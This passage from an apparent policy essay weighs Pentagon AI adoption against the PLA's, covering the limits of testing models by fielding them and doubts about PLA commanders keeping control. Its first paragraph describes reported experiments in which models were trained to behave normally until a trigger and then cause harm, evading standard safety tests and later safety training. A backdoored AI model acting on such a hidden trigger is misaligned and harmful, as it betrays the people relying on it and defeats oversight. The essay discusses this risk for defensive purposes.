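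An enemy could also plant a fault. CNAS describes experiments in which Anthropic trained models to behave normally until they encountered a particular trigger, and then to cause harm. The models passed standard safety tests, and further safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. If the PLA planted such a trigger in a model that American planners used, the Pentagon might discover it only in a war. Ordinary testing would not be enough to find it, so the Pentagon would also need to know how the developer trained the model and who had access to it.

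Supporters of speed can answer that fielding a system also tests it. Probasco and colleagues point to Ukraine, where fast experiments improved military capabilities in a short time. This works best when a failure is obvious and does little harm, as when a small drone misses a vehicle and its operator reports the miss that evening. But an analyst may never find out that a language model misread an intercepted message, so fielding is a poor way to catch such errors.

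The PLA faces these dangers too, perhaps more severely if it uses AI to make up for officers it doesn't trust. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts the PLA can keep its newspaper's promise that commanders will stay in charge. If the PLA can't, a Pentagon that knew when to distrust its own models could have an advantage over an opponent with equally good ones. To get that advantage, the Pentagon would have to fund the testers, trials and records it has recently been cutting.
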